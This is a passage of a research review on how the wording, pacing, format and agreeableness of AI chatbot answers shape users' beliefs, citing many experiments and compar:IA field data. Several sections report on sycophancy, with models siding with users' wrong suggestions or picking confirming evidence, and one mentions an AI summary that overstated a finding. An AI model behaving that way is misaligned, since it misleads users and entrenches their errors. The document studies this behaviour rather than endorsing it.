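People who call AI prose fluent often mean that it has correct grammar and a clear structure, but such prose can still be hard to read. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) compares predicted reading times for human texts and for language models' rewrites of them. The rewrites were shorter, so the predicted time for a whole text fell slightly, from 117.1 seconds to 115.6, but the predicted time per word rose from 229.9 milliseconds to 233.4. Both differences are under 2%, and neither comes from timing actual readers.

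In *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025), the AI-written explanations were harder to read than the human ones, expressed less certainty and gave less evidence. An experiment that simply swaps human text for AI text therefore changes difficulty, displayed uncertainty and content at the same time.

Knowing who wrote a text can also affect how readers rate it. *LLM or Human?* (2026) tested research abstracts that were written by people, edited by a language model or written entirely by one. Readers could not reliably tell which was which, and they relied on misleading signs such as clarity and completeness. Once they knew who had written each abstract, they rated the wholly AI-written ones lowest. An experiment that compares smooth and clumsy prose therefore needs to put the same author label on both.

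### Simpler wording

Markowitz (2024) tested simpler wording in *From complexity to clarity*. A language model wrote lay summaries of scientific papers, and participants read either these or human-written summaries. The AI summaries improved people's understanding of the science and, overall, their opinion of the scientists. But people can think well of scientists and still doubt their findings. The model also wrote its own summary of each paper, so the two versions could differ in facts and length as well as difficulty.

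Simplifying a text often changes its claims. *Generative AI as a Tool for Environmental Health Research Translation* (2023) assessed ChatGPT's summaries of five studies. The summaries scored an average of 3.9 out of 5 for quality, but one linked measures of wellbeing to cardiovascular disease when the original study had linked them to the risk of it. If readers believed that summary more than the original, the reason could be its easier wording or its stronger claim.

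Lay readers may be especially likely to miss such changes. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compares findings worded as generics ("the treatment reduces pain"), in the past tense ("the treatment reduced pain") and with a hedge ("the treatment may reduce pain"). Psychologists and biomedical researchers found the generics less credible than laypeople did. Putting a finding in the past tense also raised its credibility more among these researchers than among laypeople. The two language models tested, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, rated the generics as more credible than laypeople did, which suggests that models may be poor at detecting when they have oversimplified a finding.

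None of these experiments shows that people believe an AI's claim more when it is stated in simpler words and keeps its qualifications. The earlier finding that jargon made a text harder to read but no less credible is a reason not to assume that they do.

They also do not test language errors, which would be a simple way to make an answer less polished without changing its facts or length. Spelling mistakes might have a large effect because chatbots rarely make them. But readers might also take them as a sign that the facts are unreliable too. In that case, a drop in belief would show that polish matters, but not that ease of reading does.

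### Chat or encyclopaedia

*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,222 people. The experiments presented the same general-knowledge texts in three forms. One group watched a video of a chatbot typing out the text, another heard a voice assistant, and a third read a static encyclopaedia entry. The text was accurate for half the topics and contained factual errors, contradictions or both for the rest. Participants rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each text was.

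In both experiments, people were worse at telling accurate texts from inaccurate ones when they heard them than when they read them as encyclopaedia entries. The evidence on typed-out chat is weaker. People who watched it did worse than encyclopaedia readers in the second experiment (p = .029), but the difference was not significant in the first (p = .212). Labelling the formats ChatGPT, Alexa and Wikipedia, rather than leaving them unbranded, made no difference.

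Anderl and colleagues also measured ease of processing and social presence (the feeling of dealing with an intelligent being), each on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Typed-out chat | Voice | Encyclopaedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of processing, experiment 1 | 5.95 | 5.61 | 5.97 |
| Ease of processing, experiment 2 | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.90 |
| Social presence, experiment 1 | 3.72 | 3.41 | 2.49 |
| Social presence, experiment 2 | 3.53 | 3.26 | 2.56 |

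Ease of processing cannot explain why people found the voice assistant more credible than the encyclopaedia, because they found the voice assistant harder to follow. They found the chat and encyclopaedia text about equally easy. Social presence fits the results better, perhaps because people expect a conversation partner to be truthful. Within the experiments, people who found the texts easier to process rated them as more credible. But they rated ease only once, at the end, and people who trust a text may remember it as clearer.

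The typed-out chat differed from the encyclopaedia in layout and in appearing gradually. Adding a static conversation helps to separate these two differences. In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) showed 405 people four health texts in Polish, as an online article, a conversation with ChatGPT or a forum post. They matched the length, structure and range of information as closely as they could. Two texts were true. Of the two false texts, one promoted urine therapy and the other denied that most people with high blood pressure need medication.

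People generally rated the true texts as more credible than the false ones, but they found the false texts more credible when these appeared as a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post instead of an article. So a conversational form can make a text more credible even without an AI label. The two forms may work differently, since a forum post can sound like personal experience while a chatbot may seem neutral.

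The experiment used only two false texts, so the result could depend heavily on the claims in them. The researchers also excluded 49 people who misidentified the format they had seen. People who pay so little attention to the format may be less affected by it, so the effect could be smaller in everyday use.

In both studies, the format changed how well people told true texts from false ones. If ease of reading were responsible, it should have raised belief in both by similar amounts. A conversational format might make people less critical, or readers might already have found the true texts so credible that their ratings had little room to rise.

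### Waiting for the first word

Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, varied how long a chatbot took to begin its answer. They randomly assigned 240 American adults, all regular users of AI assistants, to a wait of 2, 9 or 20 seconds. During the wait, people saw only a pulsing cursor. The answer then appeared at 25 tokens a second, or roughly 1,100 words a minute, which is faster than most people read.

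Each person did three tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4o and could send as many prompts as they liked. Half the participants had creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, and the others had advice tasks, such as helping a colleague who struggled to concentrate at home. Afterwards, all participants rated the answers on seven-point scales.

People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful (5.76) than people who waited 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11). They also rated the answers as less useful (6.19) than the 9-second group did (6.44). These differences are about a third of a standard deviation. Tan and colleagues tested seven ratings, so one or two could differ by chance. The overall result for usefulness (p = .028) would not remain significant after a strict correction for seven tests, and the result for thoughtfulness (p = .007) would be borderline.

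The delay had no significant effect on trust, on whether the answers met expectations or on how demanding people found the work. It did not significantly change how often people sent prompts or copied and pasted text either. The kind of task had more effect on the number of prompts, which averaged 6.2 for creative tasks and 5.1 for advice. Still, the experiment was designed to detect medium-sized effects, so it could easily have missed an effect on trust as small as the one on thoughtfulness.

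The share of people who reported a delay rose from 27% after a 2-second wait to 66% after 9 seconds and 82% after 20. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 45% said it had little or no effect on them and 31% thought the AI was thinking or processing. Another 14% suspected a technical problem, including one person who wondered whether their "internet cut off". As the theories of pace predict, a blank delay can suggest deliberation to some people and a fault to others.

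People can find an answer more thoughtful without finding it more likely to be true, and a slogan is neither true nor false. Only one latency experiment here asked people whether they believed each answer, and it found no clear effect. In a master's thesis, *Investigating the Effects of Response Times in Human-AI Communication on User Perception*, Lavnikevich (2026) gave 36 people 100 questions with pre-written answers. Half the answers were wrong, and participants knew this. After they sent each question, moving dots appeared for 0.4 or 6 seconds, and then the whole answer appeared at once. They had 13 seconds to say whether they believed it. Each question had the short delay for half the participants and the long delay for the other half, so differences between questions could not explain the result.

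Lavnikevich expected quick replies to help with simple questions, which asked for a single fact, and slow replies to help with complex ones, which asked for an explanation.

| Share of answers that people believed | After 0.4 seconds | After 6 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 62.5% | 60.1% |
| Complex questions | 66.9% | 69.4% |

The delay's effect was 4.9 points more favourable for complex questions than for simple ones. This difference was in the expected direction but not significant (p = .168), and its 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to +12 is compatible with either no interaction or a fairly large one. The estimate of the delay's overall effect is more precise. Averaged over both kinds of question, the longer wait is unlikely to have raised or lowered belief by more than about three points.

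The pattern looked stronger for the one-third of questions whose answers divided people most. For these questions, the longer wait lowered belief in simple answers from 70.1% to 61.4% and raised belief in complex ones from 64.1% to 69.5%. Delay might well matter most when people have little other basis for judging an answer. But Lavnikevich looked at these questions separately only after the main result was not significant, so the pattern needs a new test. In a second experiment, 34 people heard the same answers from a synthetic voice. The interaction was again not significant, and this time people tended to believe answers more after the short delay, whatever the question.

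People believed 72.6% of the right answers and 56.6% of the wrong ones, which gives a sensitivity of about 0.43. They were poor at telling the two apart, partly because Lavnikevich had chosen questions few people could answer from memory, so delay should have had a good chance to influence them. But knowing that half the answers were wrong may have made them concentrate on the content.

Research on older kinds of algorithm suggests that a delay can also reduce trust. In experiments by Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026, *Worth the Wait?*), people judged an algorithm's predictions to be less accurate, and relied on them less, when it produced them slowly. They seem to have assumed that prediction is easy for a machine, so they did not take the extra time as a sign of care. Whether this applies to a chatbot may depend on how hard its users think the question is. Users may also have come to expect a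 wait because some chatbots visibly "reason" before answering.

### How the words appear

Once an answer begins, it can appear at different speeds. In *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025) asked 297 people to imagine writing a story or working for a tourist agency. An AI tool then continued a text for them. The researchers randomly matched the prewritten continuations with five ways of appearing on screen. People gave ratings from −2 to +2.

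| | Slow (160 words a minute) | Medium (600) | Fast (6,000) | Backwards (600) | Random order (600) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort of reading | 0.87 | 1.09 | 0.85 | −0.10 | −0.31 |
| Quality of the text | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Trustworthiness of the AI | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.39 |

The way a text appeared had a small effect on its perceived quality, although Zhou and colleagues had predicted no effect because the words were the same. Among the three displays that ran forwards, the medium speed got the highest quality rating, by at most 0.14 points, and trust did not differ significantly.

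Showing the text backwards made it far less comfortable to read and lowered trust by about 0.4 standard deviations compared with the medium speed. This could be because people trust text less when it is harder to read, but the strange display may also have suggested a fault. One participant said "it almost even seemed like it was erroring". The three forward speeds are a fairer test of reading ease, and trust differed very little between them.

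Participants' comments show how speed could affect belief in a factual answer. One said slow text creates "an illusion that the computer is using more power" and so leads people to assume the response is accurate. Others thought the fast versions lacked depth, although the speeds had been assigned at random. But the texts were fiction and business writing, so the experiment did not test belief in facts.

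Jin and Gong (2026) compared answers that appeared word by word with answers that appeared line by line. Chen, Zhu and Zheng report that people in that study accepted the word-by-word answers more readily because they felt more immersed in them. The advantage was smaller when people needed to understand the content, as they usually do when they ask a chatbot a factual question. In Chen, Zhu and Zheng's own data, from a French site where visitors compare chatbots, answers did worse when they appeared all at once.

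A comfortable pace might even lower belief in wrong answers, because readers who follow the text more closely are more likely to notice mistakes. Zhou and colleagues cite an older study of computer terminals in which people understood text better at 30 characters a second (about 300 words a minute) than at 15 or 960. To test whether streaming has this effect, researchers would need to show both right and wrong answers at each speed.

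### Which predictions have been tested

"Fluent" can mean that an answer is easy to read, quick to arrive, polished or detailed, and evidence about one of these qualities does not apply to the others. Wu and colleagues' result for detail, for example, is not evidence about smooth prose. The table compares psychology's predictions with this section's experiments on AI answers.

| Prediction | Evidence from AI answers |
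|---|---|
| Easier wording raises belief in right and wrong answers alike | No test with the same facts and length |
| Unexpected ease or difficulty matters most | No test |
| A quick reply suggests competence | No general effect on belief in Lavnikevich's text experiment |
| A slow reply suggests deliberation | Higher ratings for thoughtfulness in Tan and colleagues' experiment, but no clear effect on trust or belief |
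| Quick replies suit simple questions and slow ones suit hard questions | No significant result in two small experiments |
| Visible work during a wait raises belief | No direct test, though people accept word-by-word answers more readily |

The first prediction has the most support from research on trivia statements. It may still apply to AI answers, but the size of the effect is unknown. An experiment could also miss the effect by asking people to judge whether each answer is true. Lavnikevich's participants did this 100 times, knowing that half the answers were wrong. Everyday users often read an answer to get something done, and its wording and pace may influence them more.

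## Experiments on how the question is put

A leading question such as "Why do more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil?" can affect what the user believes in two ways. It can change what the model writes, and it can change how the user reads the answer, whatever its content.

An experiment can isolate either route. To isolate the answer route, researchers can use a hidden instruction to change the answers to people's own questions. People never see the instruction, so it can affect them only through the answers. To isolate the reading route, researchers can show everyone the same answer under different questions. Many experiments give people different questions along with the answers those questions produce, so both routes can operate at once.

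Experiments also differ in who controls the wording:

| Who controls it | Example | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Types "Why is caffeine bad for you?" | The whole request |
| The interface, openly | Puts a suggested question in the text box, or asks the user something first | The whole request |
| The interface or developer, out of sight | Adds "cover the pros and cons" to every request | Only their own question |

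### Opposite questions, different beliefs

*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 people. Most used Google, but three used AI.

The researchers first tested whether people's prior beliefs predicted the direction of their search terms. Across six topics, including caffeine, nuclear energy and petrol prices, the two were correlated at between .13 and .24. The correlation was .34 when 713 people each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of those people said they wanted to confirm what they already believed, so the confirmation bias seems to be mostly unintentional. Leading searches were a minority, making up 9% to 34% of search terms depending on the topic.

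In Study 3, Leung and Urminsky tested whether leading searches change beliefs. They randomly assigned 774 people to read ChatGPT's answer to one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad", and then rate their own belief. The table shows the difference in belief between the two groups for each topic, in standard deviations, next to the results of earlier studies in which other people ran the same searches on Google.

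| Topic | Google results | ChatGPT answers |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol prices | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Crime rates | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Nuclear energy | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Caffeine | 1.08 | 0.1 (probably a misprint) |

The caffeine figure for ChatGPT cannot be right as printed. Leung and Urminsky report p-values below .001 for all four topics, but with about 97 people in each group, a difference of 0.1 standard deviations would give a p-value of about .5. The decimal point may be misplaced. The effects for the other three topics are all about half a standard deviation, which puts the average person in one group above 69% of the other group.

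ChatGPT's answers included points from the other side. The one on caffeine's benefits, for instance, contained a warning that too much can cause insomnia and a fast heartbeat. So an answer can shift beliefs without being completely one-sided. However, the answers came from GPT-3.5, now an old model, and people did not type the queries themselves.

Leading searches explain only a small part of why people keep their beliefs. In a Google experiment with 751 people, each extra point of prior belief about caffeine was associated with a final belief 0.64 points higher when people used their own search terms. When everyone searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks" instead, the figure fell only to 0.55.

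### The same results under different questions

Leung and Urminsky also tested whether people interpret the same results differently depending on which search they think produced them. They showed 251 people identical Google results, taken from the balanced search on caffeine. One group thought the results came from a search for caffeine's benefits, another from a search for its risks, and a third from a search for both. The groups' beliefs did not differ significantly (p = .52). In the original experiment, where the results did depend on the search, the benefits and risks groups ended up 1.55 points apart on a seven-point scale.

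This is good evidence that the answer route accounted for most of the effect in the caffeine experiment, but it does not rule out a modest reading effect with chatbots. With about 84 people in each group, the test could easily have missed a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, more than half the size of the ChatGPT effects. It also used search listings on a single topic, and, unlike chatbot users, participants did not write their own questions.

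How a question is put affects beliefs somewhat less when people are reminded that a different question could have produced different results. In another experiment, 431 people searched Google for either caffeine's benefits or its risks. Before rating their beliefs, half of them considered how those beliefs might have differed if they had used the opposite search term. In this half, the beliefs of people who searched for benefits and people who searched for risks were 0.87 points apart, compared with 1.67 points among people who considered the question only after giving their ratings. Both halves used the same search terms, so the reminder probably changed how people read the results. Participants may also have guessed from it what the researchers were looking for.

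In a small study of 130 people, searching a second time did not weaken the link between prior and final beliefs.

### Balanced answers by hidden instruction

In Study 9b, 793 people asked a custom chatbot their own question about how age affects mental abilities. For half of them, ChatGPT had a hidden instruction to give the most relevant and accurate answer, in bullet points. For the other half, the instruction was to give a balanced answer with pros and cons, several perspectives and additional details. Both kinds of answer were limited to about 250 words.

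People who received the balanced answers had more positive beliefs about how mental abilities change with age (3.98 on average, against 3.40, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations). The two groups did not differ significantly in how useful or relevant they found the answers, and the sample was large enough to make a drop of more than about a quarter of a standard deviation in these ratings unlikely.

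More positive beliefs are not necessarily more accurate. If most people asked about decline, a balanced answer would make beliefs more positive on average by adding good news, whether or not the evidence supports giving it equal space. The experiment also compared only final beliefs, so it cannot show whether people who started on opposite sides ended up closer together. Balance is also a poor goal for questions with one right answer, such as the Brazil question, where a plain "no" would be better than giving both sides equal space.

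An interface can rewrite the question instead of instructing the model to answer broadly. Leung and Urminsky noticed that Microsoft's AI version of Bing changed "nuclear energy is good" to "nuclear energy pros and cons" before searching. It did not do this for every leading query, and in an experiment with 296 people, opposite queries about caffeine still led to different beliefs. An interface could also let users choose whether to search more broadly. When Leung and Urminsky described a "Search Broadly" button to 101 people, 84% were interested in using it, though people who express interest in a survey might not remember to click it.

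### How models answer leading questions

The answer route depends on a model's sycophancy, its tendency to side with the user at the expense of the truth. To find out which wordings trigger sycophancy, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, gave 14 models 42,000 factual questions. They asked each question on its own, with a correct suggestion from the user, and with an incorrect one. All 14 models were most accurate with a correct suggestion and least accurate with an incorrect one.

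The wording of the suggestion made a large difference. Accuracy fell most, from 57% to 28%, when the prompt was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" with a wrong answer in place of X. That drop may overstate the problem, because a model that repeats X has literally answered the question. Attributing the wrong answer to an expert had the next largest effect, lowering accuracy by 16 percentage points. Whether users claimed to be experts themselves or put pressure on the model mattered much less. Larger models were less affected by wrong suggestions. All the models tested have downloadable weights, so the results may not apply to the leading commercial chatbots.

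*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models, including those chatbots, on personal decisions with no correct answer, such as what to name a cat. Parikh asked about both options in every decision so that a model's own preference would cancel out. The models could reply only "yes" or "no". The table shows how often they agreed with the option in the question.

| Neutral question | Neutral wording | Ending in "right?" | Ending in "maybe?" |
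|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, after naming both options | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | 54% | 75% |

Models agreed more with a tentative user than with one who ended the question with "right?". Parikh compared "right?" with "Is Luna the better choice?" and found that newer models were less likely than older ones to be swayed by "right?". This seems to be a response to that phrase rather than a general drop in sycophancy. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by an average of 24 points, with increases in 105 of the 106 models.

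With the same models, the measured effect also depends on which neutral question the experimenter uses for comparison. Adding "right?" lowered agreement by 17 points compared with "Should I go with Luna?" but by only about 1 point compared with a question that named both options. Neither Parikh nor Seo and colleagues had people read the answers, so their results cover only the first half of the answer route, the effect of the question's wording on the chatbot's answer.

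### When the chatbot asks first

Some chatbots ask the user a question before answering. This gives the model useful information, but it may also make the user less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested both possibilities with 180 people, who each used a chatbot to make three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. For half of them, the chatbot first asked two questions about their preferences, then assembled its answer from pre-written paragraphs that matched their replies. The other half got answers based on randomly chosen preferences.

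Two of every three answers broke one of the requirements listed beside the chat. For example, a user might need a lock installed within a week and tell the chatbot they would rather install it themselves. The chatbot would recommend a self-install lock that took two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
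| Seconds spent reviewing an answer | 81 | 55 |
| Confidence in using the answer as it stood (0 to 100) | 61 | 68 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

Clarifying questions raised acceptance of correct and faulty answers by similar amounts. In signal detection terms, people's ability to tell correct answers from faulty ones (sensitivity) hardly changed, at 0.56 without questions and 0.66 with them. Their threshold for accepting an answer (criterion) fell from 0 to about −0.38. Their general trust in the chatbot did not differ significantly.

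Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a faulty answer when the error was in a part of the decision that the chatbot had asked about, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. They were also less likely to point out an error in a part the chatbot had asked about (23% against 37%).

This looks like the reading route, since answering a question about installation might make people feel that the installation was settled. But the paragraphs about those parts also matched what people had just said they wanted, while the others followed a randomly chosen preference. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of being asked from that of a personalised answer. A yoked design, in which some people read answers based on another person's replies, could separate them. The experiment also measured whether people would use a plan, which is closer to reliance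 than to belief in a claim.

### Agreeable and neutral chatbots

Hidden instructions can also make a chatbot more or less agreeable, which shows how sycophancy affects the people who read its answers. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) argue that agreeable answers can mislead even a perfectly rational user who does not know how the chatbot chose its evidence.

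Batista and Griffiths used a guessing game in which a hidden rule governs sets of three numbers, starting with 2-4-6. Suppose a user gives the chatbot the guess "even numbers rising by two" but thinks "any even numbers" is equally likely, and the chatbot offers 8-10-12 as another example. If the chatbot picked at random from the sets that fit the hidden rule, and only one in ten sets of even numbers rose by two, that example would be ten times as likely under the narrower rule, and the user's belief in that rule should rise from 50% to 91%. But a chatbot that picks examples to fit the user's guess would have offered 8-10-12 under either rule, so belief should stay at 50%. Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that users who treat such examples as random get no closer to the truth on average, while each becomes surer of their guess.

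In the experiment, the rule was "any even numbers". The 557 participants stated a guess and their confidence in it, saw another example from the chatbot, and repeated this until they had made three guesses. Hidden instructions determined how the chatbot chose its examples.

| Hidden instruction | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Pick examples that fit the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
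| Pick examples that contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Use random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| None on how to pick examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default GPT-5.1, which had no instruction on how to pick examples, had much the same effect as a chatbot told to confirm people's guesses. In a fifth group, the chatbot praised people's thinking but also had no instruction about examples, and 11.8% found the rule. Praise alone therefore did not lower the success rate below that of the default chatbot.

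People could change their guess between rounds, so their confidence ratings may refer to two different rules, and the change in confidence does not measure how much they revised their belief in one claim. The large fall in confidence with random numbers partly reflects people who had seen their first guess fail and did not yet have a better one. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether talking to GPT-5.1 was worse than thinking alone.

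In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) included such a group and found a more reassuring result. The 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided immediately or first talked to one of two chatbots. One had a style like ChatGPT's, and the other had a hidden instruction to help them "feel confident in the way they're leaning". If sycophancy makes people more extreme, the chatbots should have pushed those who leaned in opposite directions further apart.

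| | No chatbot | Ordinary chatbot | More agreeable chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's arguments that supported the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between people with opposite leanings (standard deviations) | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot favoured the user's side but still narrowed the gap between people by about a fifth. With the more agreeable chatbot, almost all of that benefit disappeared, and the gap was not significantly different from the gap with no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had expected an ordinary chatbot to widen the gap.

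These results concern choices, which can change without a change in belief. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked how sure people were that the right choice lay on one side or the other. The ordinary chatbot had no clear effect on the gap on this measure (−0.05 standard deviations, p = .18), but people became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves.

The two experiments differ in how much people could learn from an agreeable chatbot. In the number game, the chatbot's examples were the only new evidence, and an agreeable chatbot left out examples that would have exposed a wrong guess. In the decision tasks, more than a third of the ordinary chatbot's arguments went against the user's leaning, and opinions converged more when that share was higher. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it. That would explain why opinions converged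 more among people who used AI at least weekly than among those who used it less.

Experiments on politics found similar results. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones did the opposite. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, standard models had no effect in that study. Comparing an agreeable chatbot with a disagreeable one therefore gives a larger difference than comparing either with an ordinary one, but is less informative about everyday use.

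Several of these studies suggest that the content of agreeable answers matters more than their tone. Rathje and colleagues attribute the change in attitudes to a one-sided choice of facts, and people's enjoyment to validation. Fortune (2026) reports on experiments in which about 2,400 people discussed personal conflicts with a chatbot. Agreeable chatbots made people surer they were in the right, and Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers, said that giving the same content in a more neutral tone "made no difference".

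An agreeable chatbot can also leave users' mistakes uncorrected. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices answered a quiz before and after using a chatbot to solve problems. A less agreeable chatbot turned more of their wrong beliefs into neutral or correct ones than a highly agreeable one did. The p-value of .005 probably overstates the strength of the evidence, because the test treats 576 ratings as independent even though each person gave many of them.

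### Suggested prompts and requests for counterarguments

An interface that suggests a question influences the conversation openly, since the user can read and change the suggestion. Conlon and Schwardmann's interface filled the text box with an editable message that described the decision and ended with the user's leaning, such as "I'm leaning toward sending a substantial amount". Parikh's results suggest that such a statement invites agreement. *DeliberationBench* (2026), which measures how chatbots influence people's views, uses a more neutral opening that asks the chatbot to be a "discussion partner" and help the user explore their views. Both gave the same kind of message to everyone who discussed the topic with a chatbot. Randomly assigning people to a neutral opening or one that states their leaning would show whether the suggestion affects belief, but none of the experiments described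 here did this.

The closest experiment tested suggested searches for checking an answer. In *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 560 people rated the accuracy of true and false AI answers. One group saw only the answers, another also saw three fixed Google results for each, and a third got a search query that they could edit and had to run themselves. Compared with the group that saw only the answers, both groups with search results rated false answers as less accurate, but only the group that ran the searches rated true answers as more accurate. Running the search may have made people read more carefully, but they could also open more pages than the group with fixed results, so the benefit may have come from better information.

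Users can also ask a chatbot to argue against them. In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) gave six models 160 prompts that stated a belief. Some prompts asked for evidence supporting the belief, and others for evidence challenging it. The models tended to take the side the prompt asked for, even on factual topics such as whether gravity makes objects fall. A request for counterarguments may therefore produce a case against a true belief as well as a false one.

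There is little evidence on how asking a chatbot for objections affects the user's belief. In the number game, examples that contradicted people's guesses lowered their confidence, and more people found the rule than with the default chatbot (14.1% against 5.9%). But the chatbot gave those examples because of a hidden instruction, and nobody had asked for them. People may also dismiss objections from a chatbot that seems to be taking sides. Rathje and colleagues' participants saw the disagreeable chatbots as highly biased and the agreeable ones as unbiased. Asking for objections might change how people read them, by making people take them more seriously, but these experiments did not test this.

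## Evidence from deployed chatbots and from users' own accounts

Participants in experiments know they are being studied, and they often answer questions that matter little to them. Records from public chatbots avoid these problems but seldom show what users believed. Researchers can ask about beliefs and habits directly in interviews and surveys, but people don't always describe their own behaviour accurately.

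### Stored answers on a French comparison site

A software fault led to the best field evidence on how the delivery of an answer affects people's opinion of it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng analysed data from compar:IA, a French Ministry of Culture website where the public can compare chatbots. A visitor types a prompt, and two models answer it side by side. The visitor can vote for one answer or declare a tie, and only then learns which models wrote them. The site also aims to collect conversations in French, which are scarce in public datasets and make up 1.5% of one large collection, according to *compar:IA* (2026), a paper about the site.

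In March 2026 the site began storing answers to save money. When a visitor entered a prompt that the same model had recently answered, the software chose at random between requesting a fresh answer, which streamed onto the screen, and replaying a stored one. The developers meant replays to look like streaming, with short pauses between pieces of text, but the fault shortened the pauses. The median replay took 0.3 seconds, while the median fresh answer took 4.3 seconds.

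Because chance determined which visitors saw a replay, researchers can analyse the votes much like votes from an experiment. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found 1,005 votes that were not ties in conversations where at least one answer could have been a replay. Comparing answers to the same prompt, they estimate that a replay lowered an answer's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17 to 34.

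Many stored texts were streamed to some visitors and replayed to others. The 265 texts that received decisive votes in both forms won 57% of those votes when streamed and 29% when replayed. Voters could also attach labels such as "complete" or "incorrect" to the answers. The table shows the effect of a replay in percentage points.

| | Answers to the same prompt | Identical text |
|---|---|---|
| Won a decisive vote | −25.8 | −27.3 |
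| Called complete | −21.0 | −23.2 |
| Called superficial | +12.7 | +12.2 |
| Called incorrect | +8.0 | +7.0 |

Voters favored slower answers, and the labels they used to explain their votes showed the same pattern. The site's designers had expected faster answers to have an advantage because they might seem "more fluent or reliable".

### Could something else explain the votes?

The random draw seems to have worked. For a given model and prompt, visitors who saw replays were about as experienced with the site as those who saw fresh answers, and the two groups visited at similar times. Replayed answers were only 1.3% longer than fresh ones on average, and 93% of replays matched word for word an earlier answer in the public data.

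Stored answers can go out of date, but the penalty was still 24.7 points when Chen, Zhu and Zheng left out prompts that depended on the date or current events. Replays might also have changed who voted, but an analysis that allowed for this put the penalty between 29 and 40 points.

A replay could also look bad only because the answer beside it was visibly being written. Thumbs-up ratings help test this, because visitors gave them to individual answers. When both answers were fresh, 5.6% of answers got a thumbs-up. Compared with that, the rate was 3.0 points lower for a replay beside a fresh answer and 1.4 points lower for a replay beside another replay. On this measure, about half the penalty remained when neither answer was streaming. The effect may therefore be smaller in an ordinary chatbot, which shows one answer at a time.

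Only repeated prompts could trigger a replay, and ten of them account for 62% of the 11,699 answers that could have been replays. Many were short questions, such as what the capital of France is. The votes were more evenly spread, with the most-voted prompt receiving only 6% of them. Excluding that prompt, the penalty was 24.3 points. More than half the votes concerned pairs of answers that averaged over 1,500 characters, so the result does not depend on one-line answers. But it may not apply to personal questions that nobody else has asked in the same words.

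Most visitors did not cast a decisive vote either. Among all answers that could have been replays, including those nobody voted on, a replay lowered the share of wins by 1.5 percentage points and raised the share of losses by 2.3 points.

### Why a vote is not a belief

A vote records which answer a visitor preferred, not how probable they think a claim is. For example, a visitor who asks for the capital of France and reads "Paris" in both answers will believe both but may still prefer one. The site did not ask visitors what they believed before or after reading the answers.

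The "incorrect" labels are closer to a measure of belief, but they were optional and voters rarely used them. Voters chose them along with their vote, so they may have used them to justify a preference they had already formed. The data also do not record which answers were right, so if streaming makes answers more believable, the votes cannot show whether it does so equally for right and wrong answers.

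A replay also changes several things at once. The text appears faster, visitors don't see it being written, and they can't follow it as it arrives. They may think less work went into it, find it harder to read, or take it for a stock reply. The votes show that delivery affects people's preferences, but not which of these explanations is right.

### Slow answers and follow-up questions

Chen, Zhu and Zheng also studied 324,029 conversations in which both answers streamed, to see whether slower answers did better or worse. Slow answers are often longer or respond to harder questions, so the researchers relied on differences in speed caused by congestion. When a model's provider is busy, all its answers take longer than usual for their length. The researchers measured each day's congestion from other visitors' conversations, so that a visitor's own question could not affect it.

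Congestion had no clear effect on votes. If an answer took twice as long, its chance of winning changed by between −5.4 and +1.4 percentage points. This range rules out a large benefit from slowness, but not a modest drop in the chance of winning.

This is compatible with the laboratory result of Tan and colleagues, in which a longer wait for the first word made answers seem more thoughtful, because the compar:IA votes do not test that effect. compar:IA shows neither answer until both models have started writing, so a late first word delays both equally and cannot favour either one. The votes can still reflect how slowly an answer unfolds after that.

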